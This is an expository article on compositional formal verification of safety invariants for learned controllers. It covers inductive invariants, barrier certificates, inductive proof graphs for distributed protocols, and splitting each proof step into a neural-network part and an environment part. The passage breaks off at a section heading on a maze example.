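# Compositional verification of safety invariants for learned controllers

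## What it means to prove a learned controller safe for all time

A learned controller is a trained neural network that reads the state of a system and outputs the next control action, such as a steering angle or a drug dose. Engineers want to use them in cars, industrial plants and medicine, where one bad action can do serious harm. Testing covers only some of the possible runs, so formal verification aims to prove mathematically that a stated condition, called a safety invariant, holds in every state the system can reach, however long it runs. The usual way to prove a safety invariant is to find a stronger condition that, if true at one step, is still true at the next. A neural network makes even that single step hard to check, which is why researchers split the proof into smaller pieces.

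### The closed loop as a transition system

Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, set the problem up as a transition system with state variables, a condition *Init* that defines the possible starting states, and a relation *Next* between each state and the states that may follow it. A state assigns a value to every variable. A trace is an infinite sequence of states that starts in a state satisfying *Init* and follows *Next* at every step. A state is reachable if it occurs in a trace, and an invariant is a condition that holds in every reachable state.

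For a learned controller, *Next* has two parts. The network part is the equation a = f(s), where s is the state, f is the function the network computes and a is the action. The environment part relates s, a and the next state s′, where the environment is everything the controller acts on. The network keeps no memory between steps, so the state describes only the environment, and a is an intermediate value rather than part of the state.

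The environment may include chance or noise. In Zhou and Tripakis's test case, an object moves in a plane, and its horizontal position changes from x to x + 0.1a. In the noisy variant, it changes to x + 0.1·c·a, where c can be any number between 0.5 and 1, and a proof has to cover every such c. The theorem is true of this model, but it doesn't apply to a real vehicle that slips in a way the environment relation rules out.

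A much smaller system can show how the proofs work. Zhou and Tripakis use a counter that starts at 0, goes up by one at each step and returns to 0 after 3. They also give a version with a network in the loop, where the environment resets the counter if the network's output is at least 0 and otherwise adds one. We start with the plain counter. Its variable s ranges over all the integers, but only 0, 1, 2 and 3 are reachable.

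### Inductive invariants, and how a true claim can fail the test

Listing the reachable states works for a counter. It does not work for positions and speeds, which take infinitely many values. The alternative is to look for an inductive invariant, a condition *Inv* that meets three requirements:

1. Every initial state satisfies *Inv*.
2. If a state satisfies *Inv*, so does every state that can follow it by *Next*.
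3. Every state that satisfies *Inv* is safe.

By the first two requirements, *Inv* holds at step 0, then at step 1, and so on through every reachable state. By the third, all these states are safe. None of the requirements depends on the number of steps, so checking one step gives a guarantee for all time. The first and third are often trivial to check, while the second, preservation, is the hard one to prove. In the plane example, x starts between 0.3 and 0.4, the candidate invariant requires x to be between 0.25 and 0.95, and the safe range is 0.22 to 0.98, so the first and third requirements clearly hold for x. The same is true for y.

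The claim "s is not 5" is an invariant of the counter, since the counter never gets past 3. The claim holds at the start, but the proof fails because preservation must hold from every state that satisfies the claim, including unreachable ones. The state 4 is unreachable and satisfies the claim, but from 4 the counter would go to 5.

The state 4 is a counterexample to induction because it satisfies the proof's assumptions but has a next state that violates the property to be proved. Such a state need not be reachable. *Counterexamples To Induction*, a textbook chapter for beginners using the modelling tool Forge, discusses whether a failed preservation step means that the property is not an invariant. It does not. If 4 had been reachable, the counter would have reached 5, but the step from 4 to 5 looks the same in either case, so someone has to check separately whether the state is reachable.

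Adding the condition "s is between 0 and 3" fixes this. The four states that satisfy the stronger condition lead to 1, 2, 3 and 0, which also satisfy it, and none of them is 5. The condition "s is neither 4 nor 5" is also inductive, because a step could reach 4 only from 3, and 3 resets to 0. It also allows states the counter never reaches, such as 17 and −2. An inductive invariant can therefore be much looser than the set of reachable states, which helps when that set has no simple description.

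*Understanding IC3*, Bradley's introduction to an algorithm that builds inductive invariants automatically, gives an example in which the unreachable state is less obvious. Two variables x and y start at 1, and each step replaces x by x + 1 and y by y + x. Bradley calls the first requirement initiation and the second consecution. In this example y always stays at least 1, but that property alone fails consecution, because a step from the unreachable state x = −5, y = 1 gives y = −4. Adding the condition "x is at least 0" makes the proof work, since x only grows and y cannot fall while x is at least 0. Such added conditions are called lemmas. A realistic proof can need many of them, and a proof graph records which lemmas rely on which.

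Unreachable states deserve more suspicion with a learned controller than they do in a hand-written counter. With a network, whether state 4 leads to state 5 depends on the network's output at state 4, and that state may never have come up in training.

### What the tools take in and return

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver searches for values that make a logical formula with arithmetic true. It returns such values, reports that none exist, or stops without an answer. To prove preservation, one gives the solver a formula that describes a violation: a state that satisfies *Inv*, a step that *Next* allows, and a next state that violates *Inv*. If the solver finds the formula unsatisfiable, preservation holds. If it returns values, they are a counterexample to induction. For "s is not 5", the formula combines s ≠ 5, the counter's *Next* and s′ = 5, and its only solution is s = 4.

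A neural network verifier takes a network, a set of inputs (usually a box, with lower and upper limits for each input) and a condition on the outputs. Problems in the field's yearly contest have this form plus a time limit, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool can report that the property holds, report that it fails and give an input that shows the failure, or leave the question undecided. The network is stored in a file separate from the query. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), which defines the current language for such queries, explains that they deliberately differ in this way from SMT formulas, which are self-contained, so that the check runs on the same model file that is deployed.

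α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 contest, works by computing bounds. A tutorial by its developers, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, uses the toy function ReLU(2x − 1) + 3, where ReLU replaces negative numbers by 0 and leaves the rest alone. Let x run from 0 to 1. The input to the ReLU then runs from −1 to 1, so its bend lies inside the range. The method encloses the bent curve between two straight lines, and one valid choice puts the function between 3 and 3 + x. That is correct but loose: at x = ½ the true value is 3 and the upper line gives 3.5. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the tool cuts the input range and tries again. A cut at ½ removes the gap completely here, because the ReLU is a straight line on each half. A real network has a great many bends, and α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of such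 pieces at once on a graphics processor. It also searches for violations along the way, and if time runs out first the answer is "unknown", which is no evidence that the property fails.

Zhou and Tripakis could not check preservation for the whole loop with either tool as it existed in 2023. The SMT solver Z3 accepts the formula, but the network makes it enormous, and Z3 reached the one-hour limit on the larger networks. With network verifiers, they tried two encodings. The first put the environment into the conditions on inputs and outputs, but the verifiers could not express x′ = x + 0.1a, because it relates the network's input to its output. The second built the environment into the network as extra layers, but the verifiers did not support the necessary operations, even adding a network's input to its output. Noise was another obstacle, because a network gives one output per input and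 a noisy environment allows many.

Some of this is out of date. Li and colleagues give α,β-CROWN the entire loop of controller and environment as one computation, with a bounded disturbance as an additional input. The environment has to be a function built from operations the tool supports, which include products, powers and sines. VNN-LIB 2.0 now allows nonlinear arithmetic in the query, and the 2026 contest included problems about controllers and their certificates. People still adapt problems to suit the tool. In one contest problem, the proposers replaced the dynamics of a quadrotor with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so a proof applies to the approximation.

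So neither tool alone is enough today when the environment needs operations the verifier does not support, as when it is stated as a general logical relation, or when the loop is too large to bound in one piece. Whether one tool is enough also depends on what is being proved. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, points out that checking a network in isolation cannot establish that the closed loop stays safe over time. A bound on the dose for a given range of patient states covers only one action, and extending it to the whole treatment takes an argument with requirements like the three above.

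### A fixed number of steps, or all of them

Most earlier work on closed loops instead used reachability analysis. This method computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach from the initial states in one step, checks that the set avoids the unsafe states, and repeats the process from that set. The problem statement includes the number of steps. *Closing the Loop* (2026), for instance, includes a horizon of T steps in its definition of a neural feedback system, along with a set of unsafe states for each step up to T.

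This kind of analysis doesn't require anyone to find an invariant, but its result holds only up to the horizon. If the counter had no reset and 100 were the unsafe value, a 50-step analysis would find no violation, even though the counter would later reach 100. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) puts the usual limit of the tools in ARCH-COMP, a competition for verifying such systems, at a few hundred steps. For a controller that acts ten times a second, 300 steps is 30 seconds.

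Reachability analysis also loses precision, since each computed set is somewhat too large and the next step starts from that oversized set. Zhou and Tripakis ran two reachability tools, NNV and JuliaReach, over 50 steps on the plane example with nine networks of different sizes. Both tools finished within seconds in every case. Each failed to prove safety for two networks, one of which was the same for both tools. In each failure, the computed sets extended beyond a safe region that the object never actually leaves. The comparison is informal because JuliaReach does not handle discrete steps natively, and Zhou and Tripakis had to recast the example in continuous time for it.

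If the computed sets stop growing, so that one more step adds nothing new, their union satisfies the preservation requirement and the result holds for all time. For the counter, this happens after three steps, with the set 0, 1, 2, 3. With real-valued states and sets that swell at each step, it is not guaranteed to happen.

### Barrier certificates

Control engineers usually express the same idea with a function. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) calls this function a certificate and the conditions on it a proof rule. If some function meets the conditions, the system has the property. For safety, the function is a barrier certificate, which gives each state a real number whose sign separates the states proved safe from the unsafe ones.

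Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, define it for systems that move in discrete steps. Write x for the state and x′ for the state that follows when the controller acts. A function B is a barrier certificate if, for some constant λ between 0 and 1,

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x,
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x,
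- B(x′) ≤ λ·B(x) for every state x that is not unsafe.

The set of states with B(x) ≤ 0 is then an inductive invariant. It contains the initial states by the first condition, and it contains no unsafe state because B is positive on all of those. To show that each step stays in the set, take any x with B(x) ≤ 0. Since x is not unsafe, the third condition gives B(x′) ≤ λ·B(x). The right-hand side is at most 0 because λ ≥ 0 and B(x) ≤ 0, so x′ is also in the set.

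The constant λ limits how fast a trajectory may approach the boundary. Lv and colleagues describe the third condition as requiring that B not increase along a trajectory, but inside the set this is exact only for λ = 1. With λ = ½, a state where B is −2 may lead to one where B is −1. For the counter, suppose every s above 3 is unsafe and B(s) = s − 3. As s climbs from 0 to 3, B climbs from −3 to 0, so λ = 1 fails and only λ = 0 works.

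The third condition is also slightly stronger than the proof needs, because it covers safe states where B is positive, and the proof never uses those. If 5 is the only unsafe value of the counter, and B(s) is still s − 3 with λ = 0, the set where B ≤ 0 is still inductive. But B is no longer a barrier certificate, because the third condition fails at 4, which is the same counterexample as before.

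In principle, barrier certificates can prove everything that inductive invariants can, because any inductive invariant yields a barrier certificate if one sets B to 0 inside it and 1 outside and takes λ = 1. But that function jumps at the boundary, while Lv and colleagues, who represent B by a neural network, assume that B is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its value changes at no more than a fixed rate as the state changes. Sign conventions also differ between papers. Li and colleagues make their barrier function positive on the safe side and, in continuous time, constrain its rate of change instead of its next value.

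## Splitting a safety proof into a graph of lemmas

An inductive invariant for a realistic system can have dozens of lemmas, and the preservation requirement combines them all in a single formula. When a solver returns a counterexample to that formula, someone has to work out which lemma broke, what kind of step broke it and which other lemma should have prevented it. Engineers face this problem on a large scale when they verify distributed protocols, the rules computers follow to coordinate by exchanging messages. In *Interactive Safety Verification of Distributed Protocols by Inductive Proof Decomposition*, Schultz, Ashton and colleagues address it with an inductive proof graph, which replaces the large formula with many small ones and records which lemmas each one relies on. The basic construction works for any transition system, including a loop that contains a neural network. Much of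 the method's appeal is that it can hide irrelevant variables, but this requires some extra assumptions.

### Cutting the preservation formula into pieces

Write the invariant as Inv = S ∧ L₁ ∧ … ∧ Lₖ, where S is the safety property, the others are the lemmas that strengthen it, and ∧ means "and". S is one of the conjuncts, so it counts as a lemma too. With a prime for "in the next state" and ⇒ for "implies", preservation is the formula

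Inv ∧ Next ⇒ Inv′

A conjunction holds exactly when each of its parts holds, so one can prove the right-hand side one lemma at a time, using a separate formula Inv ∧ Next ⇒ L′ for each lemma L. Together, these formulas are equivalent to the original.

The proof of each lemma still assumes the whole invariant, which is usually far more than it needs. A support set for a lemma L is any set of lemmas such that, if they and L hold before a step, L holds after it. If the invariant is inductive, the set of all its lemmas is a support set for each one, but a much smaller set often works. In Bradley's two-variable system, the proof that y stays at least 1 relies on the added lemma x ≥ 0, while x ≥ 0 relies on no other lemma and so has an empty support set.

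The last split uses the form of the step relation. In a protocol, *Next* is a list of alternatives, such as a computer sending a vote, receiving one, or becoming leader. We can write it as *Next* = A₁ ∨ … ∨ Aₙ, where ∨ means "or" and each A is called an action. Every step preserves a lemma if every action does, so the lemma's proof splits into n cases, each of which can have its own support set. A lemma about who is leader may need supporting lemmas for the action that creates leaders but none for the action that sends votes. Many cases are trivial because the action doesn't change any variable that the lemma mentions.

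The graph has a node for each lemma and an action node (L, A) for each pair of a lemma and an action. An arrow runs from a lemma to every action node whose proof assumes it. If Supp(L, A) stands for the conjunction of the lemmas with arrows into (L, A), the proof obligation at that node is

Supp(L, A) ∧ L ∧ A ⇒ L′

The action node is locally valid if this formula holds for every pair of current and next states, reachable or not. A lemma is discharged when all its action nodes are locally valid, and the graph is valid when every lemma in it is discharged. Most action nodes need no support, and drawings of these graphs leave them out.

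### Why a valid graph is a proof

Schultz and colleagues prove that if a graph is valid and every lemma in it holds in every initial state, then the conjunction of the lemmas is an inductive invariant. Any step from a state that satisfies all the lemmas is an instance of some action A. For any lemma L, the assumptions of the formula at (L, A) are L, the support lemmas and A. These assumptions hold because the current state satisfies every lemma in the graph and the system takes step A, so L holds in the next state. The step therefore preserves the conjunction of the lemmas. Since the initial states also satisfy the lemmas, each lemma is an invariant. S is one of the lemmas, so every reachable state is safe.

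The graph can have any shape, so two lemmas may support each other. An earlier version of the work, *Scalable, Interpretable Distributed Protocol Verification by Inductive Proof Slicing* (Schultz, Ashton and colleagues, 2024), illustrates this with a ring counter, in which a value moves from variable a to b, then to c, then back to a. The lemma that b holds a well-formed value relies on the same lemma for a, c's lemma relies on b's, and a's relies on c's.

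This is not circular, because each arrow leads from what holds now to what holds one step later. Going once round the ring leads to the same claim about the state three steps later. The argument starts from the check on the initial states. If "well-formed" means "at most 10" and the ring starts with 12 in it, the graph is still valid, since values of at most 10 remain so as they move round, but each lemma is false at some point in every run.

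Such cycles are common in protocols that send messages. In *Interpretable Verification of Distributed Protocols by Inductive Proof Decomposition*, a talk on the method, Schultz, Tripakis and colleagues give two lemmas from Raft, a protocol for keeping servers' logs identical. Raft numbers its election periods, called terms, and labels each log entry with a term. One lemma is that no entry in a server's log has a later term than the server's current term. The other is that the first entry in a message never has a later term than the message. Servers copy entries between logs and messages in both directions, so each lemma helps prove the other.

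Part of a graph can also be valid when the whole is not. If a set of discharged lemmas relies only on its own members, and all of them hold initially, the theorem applies to that set on its own, so its lemmas are invariants regardless of the rest of the graph. If a discharged lemma relies on an unproved one, its proof is conditional on that lemma.

### Which variables matter at a node

A protocol can have a dozen variables, each of them a table with an entry for every server, and most of them are often irrelevant at a given action node. The slice of an action node is the set of variables that can matter there. Its definition assumes that an action consists of a guard, which is a condition on the current state that allows the action to happen, and an update x′ = f(D) for each variable x, where D is the set of current variables that f reads. The slice of (L, A) then contains

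- the variables in the guard of A,
- the variables in L,
- the variables that A reads when it updates the variables in L.

A program can compute the slice from the protocol's text without running the protocol. The slice is useful because, according to a theorem by Schultz and colleagues, if any support set works at a node, then one that mentions only variables in the slice also works.

The theorem is true, but the last step of their short proof is wrong. It concludes that a working support set must mention only slice variables, but one can always add a condition on an unrelated variable to a working set without breaking it. Projecting out the other variables completes the proof. Let w be the values of the slice variables and u the values of all the others. A violation at the node is a state in which L and the guard hold and L fails after the update. By the definition of the slice, whether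 a state is a violation depends only on w, so call this condition R(w). Let P(w, u) be the conjunction of a working support set, so no state satisfies both P(w, u) and R(w). Define P\*(w) to mean that P(w, u) holds for at least one u. If some w satisfied both P\* and R, there would be a u for which the state (w, u) satisfied both P and R, which is impossible. So P\* also rules out every violation, and it mentions only slice variables.

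P\* is weaker than P, so if P is an invariant, P\* is too. This matters more than the existence of a support condition, because "R is false" always serves as a support condition at a single node, but that condition is useless if R can be true in a reachable state.

P\* is an invariant, but it may still be hard to prove. In one example, three numbers x, y and z all start at 0. One action copies x into y, another adds z to x, and the lemma is y ≥ 0. The slice at the copying action is {x, y}. The support condition "x ≥ 0 and z ≥ 0" guarantees y ≥ 0 after the copy, and both actions preserve the condition. Projecting out z leaves x ≥ 0, which still guarantees y ≥ 0 after the copy. But adding z to x is guaranteed to preserve x ≥ 0 only if z ≥ 0, so the proof needs z ≥ 0 as a lemma one level further down. Slicing reduces what a person has to look at in one place, but the variables it leaves out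 at one node may be needed at the next.

### A leader election, worked backwards

Schultz and colleagues demonstrate the method on SimpleConsensus, a small protocol in which servers elect a leader, which decides on a value. A server can vote only once and may become leader when it has received votes from a quorum. A leader that has not yet decided may decide any value. Quorums are sets of servers, such as majorities, chosen so that any two quorums share a server. The protocol has six variables: the vote requests sent, a record of who has voted, the votes sent, the votes each server has received, who is leader, and what each server has decided. Its five actions are requesting a vote, sending one, receiving one, becoming leader and deciding.

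The safety property, NoConflictingValues, is that no two servers decide different values. The proof works backwards from this property. Only the action Decide changes what servers have decided, so the other four action nodes are trivial. The slice at Decide contains only the leader and decision variables, so a counterexample fits on two lines.

Suppose servers n1 and n2 are both leaders, n2 has decided v1, and n1 has decided nothing. If n1 now decides v2, the two decisions conflict. The protocol shouldn't allow two leaders, and the lemma UniqueLeaders excludes this state. The published walk-through starts with this lemma already in the graph. The solver can then return a state in which n1 is the only leader, but n2 has decided v1. If n1 decides v2, the property is violated again. The lemma LeadersDecide excludes this state by requiring every server that has decided to be a leader.

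LeadersDecide and UniqueLeaders are enough to support NoConflictingValues. If n1 decides now, it is a leader and had not decided before. Any other server that has already decided must also be a leader, by LeadersDecide, and UniqueLeaders rules that out. LeadersDecide needs no supporting lemmas, because only leaders decide and no action removes a leader. NoConflictingValues is therefore discharged and gets a green tick in the graph, but UniqueLeaders is still unproved, so the tick doesn't yet mean that the protocol is safe.

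UniqueLeaders can fail only when a server becomes leader, and the slice for that step consists of the leader variable and the votes received. In the first counterexample, n1 is already leader with no votes, and n2 becomes leader too, with votes from both servers. The solver finds this state, but a person decides how far to generalise from it. The lemma LeaderHasQuorum excludes the state by requiring every leader to have votes from a quorum. A weaker lemma, requiring every leader to have at least one vote, would also exclude it, but with three servers a similar counterexample would appear in which a leader has one vote.

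LeaderHasQuorum requires the set of votes received to equal some quorum, so it remains true after another vote arrives only if adding a server to a quorum always produces another quorum. Majorities have this property, but the overlap condition alone does not guarantee it.

The next counterexample satisfies LeaderHasQuorum. Both servers appear in both vote lists, n1 is leader, and n2 is about to become leader too. Each server has apparently voted twice, so we add the lemma NodesVoteOnce, which prohibits a server from appearing in the vote lists of two different servers. Together, the two lemmas imply UniqueLeaders, because two leaders would have quorums that share a server, and that server would be in both vote lists, violating NodesVoteOnce.

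NodesVoteOnce in turn needs lemmas that every vote a server has received corresponds to a vote message, and that no server has sent vote messages to two different candidates. Proving the second of these requires another lemma, that a server which has sent a vote is recorded as having voted. The guard on sending a vote then prevents a second vote. The finished graph has eight lemmas and five actions, giving 40 action nodes, only four of which need support.

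| Lemma | Action | Support set | Slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoConflictingValues | Decide | UniqueLeaders, LeadersDecide | leader, decided |
| UniqueLeaders | BecomeLeader | LeaderHasQuorum, NodesVoteOnce | leader, votes |
| NodesVoteOnce | RecvVote | VoteRecvdImpliesVoteMsg, VoteMsgsUnique | voteMsg, votes |
| VoteMsgsUnique | SendVote | VoteMsgImpliesVoted | voteMsg, voteReqMsg, voted |

### Letting a program write the lemmas

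In the 2024 version, a program makes the choices that a person made above. The technique is called inductive proof slicing, and the tool that carries it out is Scimitar. The user supplies the protocol, the safety property and a grammar, which here is a list of simple statements such as "server i is a leader" or "server i is in j's vote list". The tool builds lemmas by combining these statements. At each action node that is not yet locally valid, it

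1. computes the slice and drops every statement that mentions a variable outside it,
2. generates up to 10,000 counterexamples to induction at that node,
3. samples candidate lemmas, 80,000 per round in the experiments, and discards any that is false in a stored collection of reachable states,
4. adds the candidate that excludes the most counterexamples, and repeats from step 3 until no counterexamples are left.

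If it runs out of candidates or time, it marks the node as failed and continues with other nodes. The greedy choice in step 4 resembles that of endive, an older tool that does not use a proof graph (Schultz, Dardik and Tripakis, 2022, *Plain and Simple Inductive Invariant Inference*).

Slicing reduces both the number of candidates and the number of states to check them against. For the Decide node of SimpleConsensus, it cuts the number of candidates of a given size from 18,312 to 448. With three servers and two values, the tool stores 110,464 reachable states, but only 10 are distinct when restricted to the leader and decision variables. In one of these, there is no leader and nobody has decided. In the other nine, one of the three servers is leader and has decided nothing, the first value or the second. A candidate that mentions only these variables is true in all 110,464 states exactly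 when it is true in the 10. The reduction varies a lot from node to node. At the SendVote node of the same graph, Schultz and colleagues still have 21,887 states to check, a fivefold reduction.

Schultz and colleagues compared Scimitar with endive on six protocols. Endive was about twice as fast on the two smallest, taking 3 minutes on two-phase commit, where Scimitar took 6, and 7 minutes on SimpleConsensus, where Scimitar took 12. On the replication protocol Zeus, Scimitar took 17 minutes and endive took 82. Endive found no invariant within eight hours on the other three. Scimitar took 8 minutes on the replication protocol Hermes, 1.7 hours on Lamport's Bakery algorithm, which keeps two processes from using a shared resource at once, and just under 4 hours on AsyncRaft, a detailed model of Raft that includes messages in transit.

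These results support the claim that slicing helps on larger protocols, but the experiment compared against only one other tool, which came from the same research group. The running times also exclude the human work of writing the grammar. An earlier attempt on AsyncRaft failed at one node because the grammar had no statement relating the votes that servers had recorded to the vote requests in transit. Both variables were in the node's slice, which helped the researchers see what to add.

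The AsyncRaft proof was also smaller than the name suggests, using 9 lemmas to establish that no two leaders have the same term. The later talk gives automated results for a stronger property, that a leader's log contains every entry any server has from the leader's current term. Schultz and colleagues report 31 lemmas and about 14 hours of computing for that proof, and 27 lemmas and about 4.5 hours for the Bakery algorithm.

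### Handing the lemmas back to people

The later paper keeps the graph and the slices but has a person write the lemmas. Schultz and colleagues argue that when an automated tool fails on a large protocol, its user learns little about how to finish the proof by hand. In the interactive procedure, the graph starts with only the safety property. While any action node is not locally valid, the user picks one such node, studies a counterexample there, writes a lemma that excludes it, and adds the lemma to the graph with an arrow to that node. The new lemma brings its own action nodes, which may also need supporting lemmas. Scimitar displays the graph and shows each counterexample with only the variables in the slice. Schultz and colleagues list restoring automated lemma search at individual nodes as future work. Lemmas could also come from other sources, such as IC3 or a language model.

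This loop isn't guaranteed to end, and the procedure doesn't test whether a new lemma is true. If a lemma holds initially but fails in some later reachable state, then some step from a reachable state breaks it. True lemmas cannot exclude the state before that step, so the action node for the step stays open until someone withdraws the lemma or adds another false one. Schultz and colleagues assume that engineers have already searched the protocol for bugs, so that the safety property at the root is probably true.

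Scimitar relies on three other tools to check protocols written in the specification language TLA+. Two of them, the model checkers TLC and Apalache, look for counterexamples in finite instances, such as a protocol with three servers. TLC examines individual states and samples them at random, while Apalache works with logical formulas. Neither search proves anything about larger numbers of servers, a limit that takes a different form when states are real numbers. Schultz and colleagues used the third tool, the TLA+ proof system TLAPS, to check complete proofs of the final graphs for any number of servers.

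Schultz and colleagues built graphs for five protocols this way:

| Protocol | Variables | Actions | Lemmas | Median slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleConsensus | 6 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| TwoPhase | 6 | 7 | 16 | 3 |
| AbstractRaft | 4 | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| Bakery | 6 | 14 | 27 | 4 |
| AsyncRaft | 12 | 11 | 39 | 5 |

TwoPhase is two-phase commit, in which several databases must all commit a transaction or all abort it, and AbstractRaft is a model of Raft that leaves out the messages. The share of variables that slicing hides depends on the protocol. In AbstractRaft, the median slice has three of the four variables, so it hides only one. In AsyncRaft, the median slice has five of the twelve, and different parts of the graph involve quite different variables. These counts are only a rough guide to difficulty, because a single variable can hold the complete logs of all the servers.

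The main test was AsyncRaft, where the safety property is that servers agree on the log entries they have committed. The proof is 920 lines long. Schultz and colleagues knew of no earlier inductive invariant for a TLA+ model of Raft at this level of detail. Finding the 39 lemmas took them about three person-weeks, compared with the one to two person-months they cite for another protocol with a smaller invariant.

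That comparison was not controlled. The protocols were different, and two of the four researchers had also worked on the earlier proof, so they came to Raft with more practice. The researchers were also using a method and a tool they had designed, and they report no trial with other users. The three weeks show that people who know the method well can finish a proof of this size with it. Measuring how much of the time saved is due to the graph rather than experience would take an experiment in which comparable people prove the same protocol with and without the graph.

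## Separating the neural network from its environment in each proof step

A proof graph breaks preservation into many small formulas, but when a learned controller chooses the action, each formula about a control step still contains the whole network. Splitting the invariant into lemmas therefore doesn't remove the obstacle that stopped Z3 on the larger networks. Zhou and Tripakis remove it by splitting the proof of each control step into a part that concerns only the network, which goes to a network verifier, and a part that concerns only the environment, which goes to an SMT solver. The two parts are joined by a bridge predicate, a condition on the state and the action that follows from the network and is strong enough to prove the environment part.

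### The two halves and why they add up to a proof

Write Env(s, a, s′) for the environment's relation between the state, the action and the next state. The undivided preservation check is

Inv(s) ∧ a = f(s) ∧ Env(s, a, s′) ⇒ Inv(s′)

The divided check replaces it with two formulas:

- network half: Inv(s) ∧ a = f(s) ⇒ Bridge(s, a)
- environment half: Bridge(s, a) ∧ Env(s, a, s′) ⇒ Inv(s′)

The two halves together prove the original condition. In any step that starts in a state s satisfying *Inv*, the network outputs a = f(s), so the network half gives Bridge(s, a). The environment then moves to some s′ that Env allows, and the environment half gives Inv(s′). The environment half doesn't contain f, so the SMT solver doesn't have to reason about the network.

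Conversely, if *Inv* is preserved, the bridge "Inv(s) and a = f(s)" makes both halves true. The network half is then trivial, but the environment half is the original formula, which still contains the network. A useful bridge is loose enough to write down briefly but tight enough for the environment half to hold.

### Why the bridge has to mention the state

The simplest candidate for a bridge is a condition on the action alone, such as a range that contains every output of the network. Zhou and Tripakis use their counter to show that such a condition can fail even when the invariant is inductive. The network outputs −1 in states 0, 1 and 2, and 1 in state 3. An output of at least 0 resets the counter, so in these four states the loop behaves like the plain counter, and "s is between 0 and 3" is inductive.

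Any bridge over actions alone has to accept −1, because the network outputs −1 in state 0. Such a bridge doesn't depend on the state, so it also accepts −1 in state 3. The environment then moves from 3 to 4, which makes the environment half false. Adding *Inv* to the assumptions of the environment half doesn't help, because 3 satisfies *Inv*. The network never outputs −1 in state 3, but the bridge doesn't record which output belongs to which state.

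A bridge over states and actions keeps it: "s is 0, 1 or 2 and a = −1, or s = 3 and a = 1". The environment half now leads only to states 1, 2, 3 and 0. By the converse above, such a bridge always exists if the invariant is inductive.

For a real network, nobody can list the output for every state. Zhou and Tripakis instead build the bridge from cells, box-shaped pieces of the state space that together cover the invariant exactly. If p₁, …, pₙ are the cells and ψᵢ is a bound on the network's output that holds throughout pᵢ, the bridge is

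(p₁ ∧ ψ₁) ∨ … ∨ (pₙ ∧ ψₙ)

The network half then holds because any state in the invariant lies in some cell pᵢ, where the network verifier has already proved that the output satisfies ψᵢ. The environment half splits into n formulas, pᵢ ∧ ψᵢ ∧ Env ⇒ Inv′, one for each cell. These formulas are independent, so a computer can check them in parallel. They also resemble the obligations at action nodes, so a proof graph can include cells.

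### The algorithm, step by step

It remains to find suitable cells. The algorithm starts with a single one and cuts only where it has to:

1. Begin with an empty bridge and a queue that holds one cell, the whole candidate invariant.
2. If the queue is empty, report that the invariant is inductive and return the bridge. Otherwise take a cell p from the queue.
3. Get from the network verifier a bound ψ on the outputs for all states in p.
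4. Ask the SMT solver whether every step from a state in p, with an action within ψ, ends inside the invariant. If so, add p ∧ ψ to the bridge and go back to step 2.
5. If not, ask whether every such step ends outside the invariant. If so, stop and report that the invariant is not inductive, with p as the evidence.
6. If neither holds, cut p into smaller cells, put them in the queue and go back to step 2.

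Zhou and Tripakis use AutoLiRPA, the part of α,β-CROWN that computes output bounds, for step 3 and Z3 for steps 4 and 5. Their program splits a cell at the midpoint of every dimension, so a two-dimensional cell becomes four.

The plane example shows why cutting helps. The step x′ = x + 0.1a must keep x between 0.25 and 0.95. Suppose x runs from l to u in some cell and the verifier bounds a between α and β. The solver may pair any x in the cell with any a within the bounds, so step 4 succeeds for x only if l + 0.1α ≥ 0.25 and u + 0.1β ≤ 0.95. For the initial cell, l is 0.25 and u is 0.95, so α and β must both be 0, and any controller that moves the object horizontally fails the check.

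After the first cut, at x = 0.6, the left-hand cells allow any a from 0 to 3.5, and the right-hand cells allow any a from −3.5 to 0. The controller is meant to bring x to between 0.8 and 0.9, so a sensible network moves right at 0.6 and the right-hand cells fail again. The next cut is at 0.775, and between 0.6 and 0.775 the output may then be as high as 1.75. A cut therefore relaxes the requirement on the network away from the edges, and it usually tightens the verifier's bounds as well. Cells that touch the edge at 0.95 still require a to be at most 0, however small the cells are.

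### Proving that an invariant is not inductive

A failure at step 4 is inconclusive by itself, because the solver may have found a state and an action that both lie within the bounds even though the network never chooses that action in that state. Step 5 prevents the algorithm from cutting forever when the candidate is wrong.

The check is sound because it requires every step from the cell with an action in ψ to leave the invariant. The cell is not empty, all its states satisfy the invariant, and the network's true output lies within ψ. Zhou and Tripakis also assume that the environment always allows at least one next state. If the check succeeds, then at least one real step leaves the invariant.

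However, the test can miss real failures when the environment can respond in more than one way. In the noisy plane, the factor c scales each move by anything from 0.5 to 1. Suppose a controller never moves the object vertically and its output a is 15 times the remaining distance to 0.95. With c = 1, the object moves 1.5 times that distance and overshoots the edge, but with c = 0.5 it moves 0.75 times that distance and stays inside. The invariant is therefore not inductive, yet from every state some value of c keeps the object in the box. As a result, neither step 4 nor step 5 can ever succeed, and the algorithm keeps cutting without terminating.

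An extra test that takes little computation would catch this failure. It runs the network on a single state, such as the centre of the cell, and uses the solver to search for an environment choice that leads from that state out of the invariant. Any such choice gives a real counterexample to induction, because the action is the one the network takes in that state.

The algorithm can also run forever on an invariant that *is* inductive, even without noise. Let a be twice the distance to 0.95, so that each step covers a fifth of the distance and never overshoots. In a cell of width w that touches the edge, a ranges from 0 to 2w. The solver pairs x = 0.95 with a = 2w and gets 0.95 + 0.2w, which is outside. A narrower cell reduces this overshoot but never eliminates it, because the algorithm's form of bridge bounds the output by constants on each cell. The general definition of a bridge also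 allows bounds that vary with the state, and a ≤ 2(0.95 − x) would immediately prove the invariant inductive.

Zhou and Tripakis acknowledge that termination is not guaranteed. In their experiments every run ended.

### What happened in the maze

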